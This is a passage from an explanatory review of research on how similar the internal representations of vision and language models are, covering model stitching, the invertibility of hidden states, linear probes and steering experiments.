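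### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that newer ones did not follow the original trend. Their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests kept rising, but their agreement with the vision model DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued for tests closer to next-word prediction.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that poor captions weaken the correlation between language models' performance and their agreement with a vision model. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. It was 0.66 with careful human descriptions, and 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. The quality of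 the captions therefore seems to matter more than their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with performance on grade-school mathematics, which may depend less on knowledge that pictures also contain.

Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained vision and language models reached neighbour scores above 0.3 when the captions were good. CLIP, which learned from matched images and captions, scored lower. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But the researchers used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their results concern the same coarse agreement.

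Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats each caption as a noisy measurement of a scene. One person mentions the dog and another the sofa, so a model that responds strongly to such differences gets a low score even if its average embedding of the scene fits the vision model well. Under the assumption that the noise in different observations is unrelated,

measured CKA = CKA of the average embeddings × reliability of images × reliability of captions

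where each reliability lies between 0 and 1. Kutlu estimated the factors from videos with 20 captions each. For Pythia-6.9B, a language model, the reliability of a single caption was 0.35, so caption noise alone hid about two-thirds of the alignment. A sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters beat every 7-billion-parameter model on single captions. After the correction it scored 0.52, behind Pythia's 0.55.

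The correction did not reveal a general trend towards convergence. On single captions of photographs, CKA with DINOv2 rose with model size in the BLOOM family, barely changed in Qwen2.5 and fell in Pythia. Lower caption reliability explained much of the fall in Pythia. Because Kutlu's estimates remove the inflation caused by width, they also show that global similarity can be substantial even where it does not grow with model size.

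### Joining two networks

Two models with almost identical embeddings can still give different outputs. On the four-point square, networks with identical embeddings gave different answers to half the inputs, and wide networks can match almost any similarity matrix without changing their function. Researchers therefore distinguish *representational* similarity, which compares embeddings, from *functional* similarity, which also involves what the network does with them. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses *model stitching* to study functional similarity.

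Stitching joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small trainable layer s:

stitched output = B_late(s(A_early(x)))

Training changes only s. The *stitching penalty* is the stitched network's error minus B's own error. If it is close to zero, A's early layers provide the features that B's later layers use. Unlike CKA, this test is unaffected by features that B doesn't use, and it can show that one representation is better than another.

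Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched together image classifiers that had started from different random weights, which raised error by at most 3 percentage points. The increase was at most 5 points when one of the networks had learned without labels, although the similarity between such networks, as measured by CKA, ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Early layers trained on more data could improve a weaker network. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and others in which a single linear layer stitched a vision model to a language model well enough to caption images and answer questions about them.

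A successful stitch shows that B can use A's embedding, but it does not show that A uses it in the same way or that the two networks compute the same function. On the square, either network's embedding works perfectly with the other's readout, and the stitched network computes the same function as the network that supplied the readout.

### How much does the joining layer do?

The joining layer could also learn to solve part of the task. Bansal and colleagues kept it simple, usually linear, and checked that replacing A with an untrained network gave a high penalty, especially at later layers. This suggests that the joining layer doesn't solve the whole task, though it may still solve part of it.

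In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found, worryingly, that they could feed the output of a late layer in one small ResNet into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. An early layer normally receives information that has been processed much less, so the layer joining the two networks was probably not reproducing the early layer's usual input. They suggest that it produced a different input that happened to lead to the right answers.

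Tight clusters could also make stitching too easy. If A's embeddings have collapsed to ten separate points, one per class, a linear layer can usually move those points to positions that B's readout classifies correctly. A network that recognises ten bird species by their calls could then work with the readout of one that recognises them from photographs, but this would show only that both networks separate the same ten species.

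One alternative is to train the joining layer to reproduce B's usual embedding instead of the correct answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares the two approaches. According to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper found that training on answers can produce embeddings unlike any B normally receives, and that matching embeddings is often more reliable for analysis.

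Mai and colleagues found that the training method can make compatible models look incompatible. They joined DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, a model of the same depth (24 layers) that was trained on images and text, and tested the combined model on a set of satellite images.

| Training of the joining layer | Accuracy, joined at layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On correct answers only | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
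| First to match SigLIP 2's embedding at the join, then on answers | 33.1% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| First to match SigLIP 2's final embedding, then on answers | 51.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, a better training method doubles accuracy for the same models. A high penalty may therefore mean only that training failed to find a good joining layer. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that randomness in this training can make the results unstable.

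For comparison, linear probes on the unmodified models scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2. To check how much of the gain came from the joining layer, here a small nonlinear network, Mai and colleagues inserted the same layer between two parts of a single model. The stitched models still did better. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 had compatible embeddings, but each model seems to have contributed something the other lacked.

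### Moving a direction from one model to another

A stricter test allows only a rotation between the models and checks it on concepts that played no part in fitting it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did this with directions that affect a model's output. At a chosen layer, they estimated how small changes in the embedding affect the final embedding, averaged over many texts. If the matrix J describes this effect and u is a word's row in the readout, then

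v = Jᵀu

is the direction that most increases the word's score. Each model has one such vector per word, so Murphy and Brostow could fit a rotation from one model's vectors to another's using some words and test it on others.

Between language models, the rotation steered outputs 92% as well as the best unrestricted linear map. It also worked from a language model to a vision-language model. Researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into the part of Qwen3-VL-2B that processes images. When they added it to the embeddings of a dog photograph, Qwen3-VL-2B answered "elephant". The effect was limited to the part of the image where they added the direction.

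Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained on images labeled with class numbers, without any text. They fitted a rotation on just under 600 class names and tested it on 120 other classes. Directions from a language model still raised the score of the right class above almost all others, and directions from the classifiers could also steer the language model.

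This is better evidence of a shared function than a high CKA score, because the experiment changes what the second model does. The result is also stronger than the theorem about equal probabilities implies, since that theorem allows any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. But each direction describes only the average effect of a small push towards one word. Two models could respond the same way to a push towards "elephant" and still use different steps to recognise an elephant.

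## The last hidden state of a language model: what it contains and what the model uses

Murphy and Brostow steered a model with the direction from "dog" to "elephant" and showed that the model uses that direction. Researchers have run this kind of test on very little of what embeddings contain. There is a lot to test in a language model, because a single embedding may contain the entire prompt.

A language model computes an embedding, often called a *hidden state*, for every token at every layer. The readout predicts the next token from only one of these, the last token's state in the last layer. This state is the final embedding of the whole text so far.

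### The whole prompt in one vector

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts have different last hidden states, with probability one over the random starting weights.

A toy model shows why this is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that each prompt has two tokens, each token is a number, and the last state is a single number:

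r = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂

The prompts (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the states w₁ + 2w₂ and 2w₁ + w₂, which are equal only if w₁ = w₂. This condition is a line in the plane of all possible weights, and randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing on it. Every other pair of prompts adds one more line, and a finite number of lines still has no area. A single number is therefore enough to identify the prompt, though the states of two different prompts can be very close. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.001, the two states are 3.002 and 3.001.

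The proof for transformers follows the same idea. The squared distance between two prompts' last states is a *real-analytic* (extremely smooth) function of the weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues describe weights that give the two prompts different last states, for example by making one attention head put almost all its weight on the first token that differs. They also show that gradient descent can't concentrate randomly spread weights on the set with no volume, so training preserves the property.

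The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, a maximum prompt length, and weights that are exact real numbers. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector in the embedding table. The theorem also holds before training starts, so it doesn't show what a model has learned.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for exceptions in real models by comparing the last states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. They counted two states as a match if the distance between them was below one millionth. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again with no match.

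Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering prompts, SIPIT, uses the states of all the tokens at one layer, not just the last state. Each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so SIPIT can work from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without a mistake. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, applied a different search to the states of all tokens at GPT-2's last layer. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it ran longer and checked more candidates. Most errors involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

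### Rounding and long prompts

Real models round their numbers, so the theorem can't hold for every prompt. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, and two ordinary texts might never have the same state.

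In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested how much rounding matters in practice by rounding the last-token states of Llama 3 and Qwen models. No sampled prompts collided at 8 bits per number, but some did at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the states.

Length may be a more serious problem. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that the last states of some nearly identical prompts move closer together as the prompts get longer, until a computer can't tell them apart. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) gives a general limit. In a prompt of n tokens, changing one token before the last can change the last state by at most

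C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model. The limit exists because attention has to divide its weight among all the tokens, so no single token can keep a large share as the prompt grows. With two layers, the limit falls steadily with length. With 32 layers, however, it only starts to fall at about 29 trillion tokens, so it doesn't tell us much about the prompts that people write.

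*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the one-to-one theorem from the last state to the model's next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding. In principle, then, changing any token in the prompt changes the output at least slightly. It is therefore more informative to ask how much a piece of information affects a particular answer than whether the model uses it at all.

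Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information is not why a probe fails. By the same argument, we already know the information is there, so a probe's success doesn't reveal its presence.

### What a probe adds

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the state's coordinates is enough to recover the information. The one-to-one theorem doesn't guarantee this, because encrypted states can also be one-to-one, and a linear probe recovers nothing from them.

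But a probe also learns from its own training examples. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. It could learn to label the embedding of "walk" as a verb without using any information the model encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

The standard check is a *control task*, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced. The researcher gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, while another scores 93% and 60%. The second is better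 evidence that the embeddings encode parts of speech, although its accuracy on the real task is lower. In the paper's part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy.

Control tasks are based on the assumption that success on the random labels comes from the probe alone, but the embedding may help by preserving which word it represents. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption for this reason, after a probe scored 74.5% on a control task and 94.3% on the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has the same label everywhere in a control task.

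*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. If the embeddings make the labels easy to learn, the message is short. This measure was more stable than accuracy when the researchers changed the probe's settings.

None of these checks can show that the model uses the information.

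### Geometry that models encode but do not report

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, compared probes with the models' own answers. They gave eight language models technical drawings described as lists of shapes and coordinates. The task was to choose one of eight labels for a pair of shapes, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint".

They trained linear probes at eight depths and kept the best layer for each model, which was never the last layer. The scores below are F1, averaged over the eight labels. F1 penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.125.

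| Model | Layer of the probe | Probe's score | Score of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 of 36 | 0.691 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 of 32 | 0.725 | 0.344 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 0.716 | 0.141 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 of 32 | 0.714 | 0.028 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14 of 32 | 0.716 | 0.129 |

A model that always gives the same answer would score 0.028, and Mistral answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Some of the gap could therefore come from a preference for certain labels. But when Liang and colleagues corrected for this, the eight models still scored only 0.142 to 0.380.

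Shuffling the labels lowered the probes' scores by more than 0.55, so the probes had not just memorised their examples. But probes on untrained copies of the models still scored 0.475 to 0.546, so a large part of the score doesn't depend on anything the models learned. This is even more true of a second property, whether the drawing as a whole has too few constraints, too many or the right number. Probes for this property scored 0.676 to 0.690 on untrained models and 0.718 to 0.739 on trained ones.

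Liang and colleagues also added noise to one shape in the input to Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, then restored that shape's original states at a single layer. Restoring them at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. Because the experiment measured the probe's predictions and not the model's answers, it shows how the information reaches the layer where the probe reads it, but not whether the model uses it there.

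They tried to steer the model's own answers by moving the states of both shapes along the difference between the average states for "no constraint" and "parallel", either at layer 4 or at the probe's layer. At the highest strength, this changed at most 7% of answers to "parallel", compared with up to 8.2% for random directions.

Further training on 400 labelled examples raised the scores of the three models' own answers to between 0.637 and 0.699. The training may have taught the models to report relations they already encoded, or it may have changed what they encode. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their results.

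### A signal in Gemma that does not steer its bets

People tend to take more risks after a loss that is only on paper than after one they have settled. Economists call this the *realization effect*. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, roughly the middle of the model. They used 756 pairs of prompts in which an outcome was either settled or still open, and subtracted the average state for open outcomes from the average for settled ones.

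In 91.1% of 756 new pairs of prompts, the prompt with the settled outcome lay further along the resulting direction. The figure was 80.6% for 324 pairs in which the model had to choose a bet or an investment.

Walsh and Barkett then added the direction to the state of the final token at layer 18 while Gemma chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength of the push. Pushing towards "open" also raised the average bet, by 12 francs, although it should have lowered it. The median change was zero in every case.

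A comparison without steering gave a similar result. The distance between two prompts along the direction had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference between Gemma's bets on them. The correlation should have been higher if the direction affected Gemma's choices.

### Could the intervention have been wrong?

One possible objection to both studies is that the models do use the information, but the researchers moved the hidden state in the wrong direction or not far enough.

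Weak steering is probably not the main problem in Gemma. Walsh and Barkett point out that if the push had only been too weak, reversing it should still have moved bets in the opposite direction. On the betting prompts, settled and open outcomes differed by an average of 137 along the direction. If this figure is in the same units as the steering strength, the strongest push, at 150, was slightly larger than that difference.

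The direction is more doubtful. Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to say whether each outcome was settled or open, and a push of 100 towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. This check used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice. Still, a direction that barely affects the answer to a direct question is a poor tool for testing whether the same information affects bets. Without steering, Gemma was also right only 52% of the time, so it may make little use of the distinction.

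The best support for the reply comes from much smaller networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten recurrent networks with 256 units each. Each network received noisy information about motion and colour, and a cue indicating which one to judge. Linear regression found one direction that predicted the motion signal and another that predicted the colour signal, each explaining about 77% of the variance. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

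The networks must have used motion and colour, since they could not have done the task without them. Saha and colleagues then searched for larger subspaces. Removing a 15-dimensional motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. Removing the colour subspace had the reverse effect. When they repeated the search with shuffled targets, they found almost no such separation. The single directions contained the information, but the networks could work without them because they also had it elsewhere.

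Both language-model studies steered along a single direction at a time, so the models may still use the information through a larger subspace. The evidence from the drawings doesn't depend on steering. The models gave the wrong answers while a probe could recover most of the right ones, so the models did not use this information well for those answers.

### Separate subspaces for syntax and meaning

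Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces in GPT-2 XL and two smaller Pythia models. They mainly used the second-to-last layer and averaged the states of all the tokens in a sentence. For each sentence, they generated paraphrases, as well as sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. They then trained a linear map to split the averaged state into a syntactic part, a semantic part and a remainder.

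To test the syntactic part, they hid one sentence with the same structure among 70 paraphrases and checked whether it was the nearest neighbour. To test the semantic part, they hid one paraphrase among sentences with the same structure. The table shows how much worse the other part did at each task, from 0 (both parts did equally well) to 1 (the other part never found the match).

| Transformation allowed | Syntax | Meaning |
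|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Any invertible linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Individual units therefore mix syntax and meaning, but a rotation can largely separate the two. The method doesn't always find a separation. When Saha and colleagues assigned labels at random in a similar experiment with an image model, scores were close to zero.

Subspaces were removed from the recurrent networks, but neither subspace was removed from a running language model. The language results therefore show how the information is arranged, but not whether the model uses syntax and meaning separately. A model could keep the two apart in this layer and still combine them in every prediction.

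### Tokens that training missed

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's behaviour from the vectors alone. GPT-2's vocabulary includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token because it appeared often in the text used to build the vocabulary. Tokens like this can be almost absent from a model's training text, and they can make the model behave strangely.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched the weights of many models for tokens the models had not learned. If a token is never the right answer, training lowers its score in every context. The readout rows of all such tokens receive nearly the same changes, so they end up close together. Land and Bartolo therefore started from tokens they knew a model had never seen and looked for others with similar vectors. They then prompted the model to repeat each candidate, because a model that can't repeat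 a token has probably not learned it.

This inference is safer than most because it relies on a known effect of training and can be tested with a single prompt. It also concerns only whether the model has learned a token at all, which is a simpler question than how the model uses it.

### How the role of a state changes with depth

Whether an intervention works also depends on the layer and the token. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with questions such as "Six months from August is". They steered the models in two ways at every layer. One targeted the input, for example by moving the state of the token "August" towards the average state of "May". The other targeted the answer, by moving the state of the last token towards its average in questions that the model answers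 with a different month.

Changing the input worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked in the last third. The switch was quite sharp and happened at about the same depth for questions about weekdays and hours. A natural explanation is that by then the model has copied what it needs from "August" to the last token, so later changes to "August" have no effect.

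This pattern makes the Gemma result harder to interpret. Walsh and Barkett changed a property of the input at the last token, about halfway through the model. Haim and McNamee changed input properties only at the input tokens, and their changes at the last token had little effect until later layers. Walsh and Barkett suggest trying layers 14 to 22 and all token positions. Liang and colleagues did steer the input tokens at an early layer, where steering worked for the month questions, but it still failed.

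The geometry also changes with depth. Haim and McNamee compared states from Wikipedia sentences with the models' next-token probabilities. In early layers, the angle between two tokens' states was unrelated to how much their predictions differed, but in later layers, states at a smaller angle tended to have more similar predictions. In the month questions, changing only the direction of the last token's state in late layers was enough to change the answer, while changing only its length had almost no effect. Length has little effect partly because these models rescale the last state to a standard size just before the readout.

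The last layer is therefore useful for studying what a model is about to output, but much less useful for studying how the model computed it. For example, "six months from August" and "three months from November" both lead to February, so their last states should point in similar directions. The conversion to numbers and back that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B happens in earlier layers.
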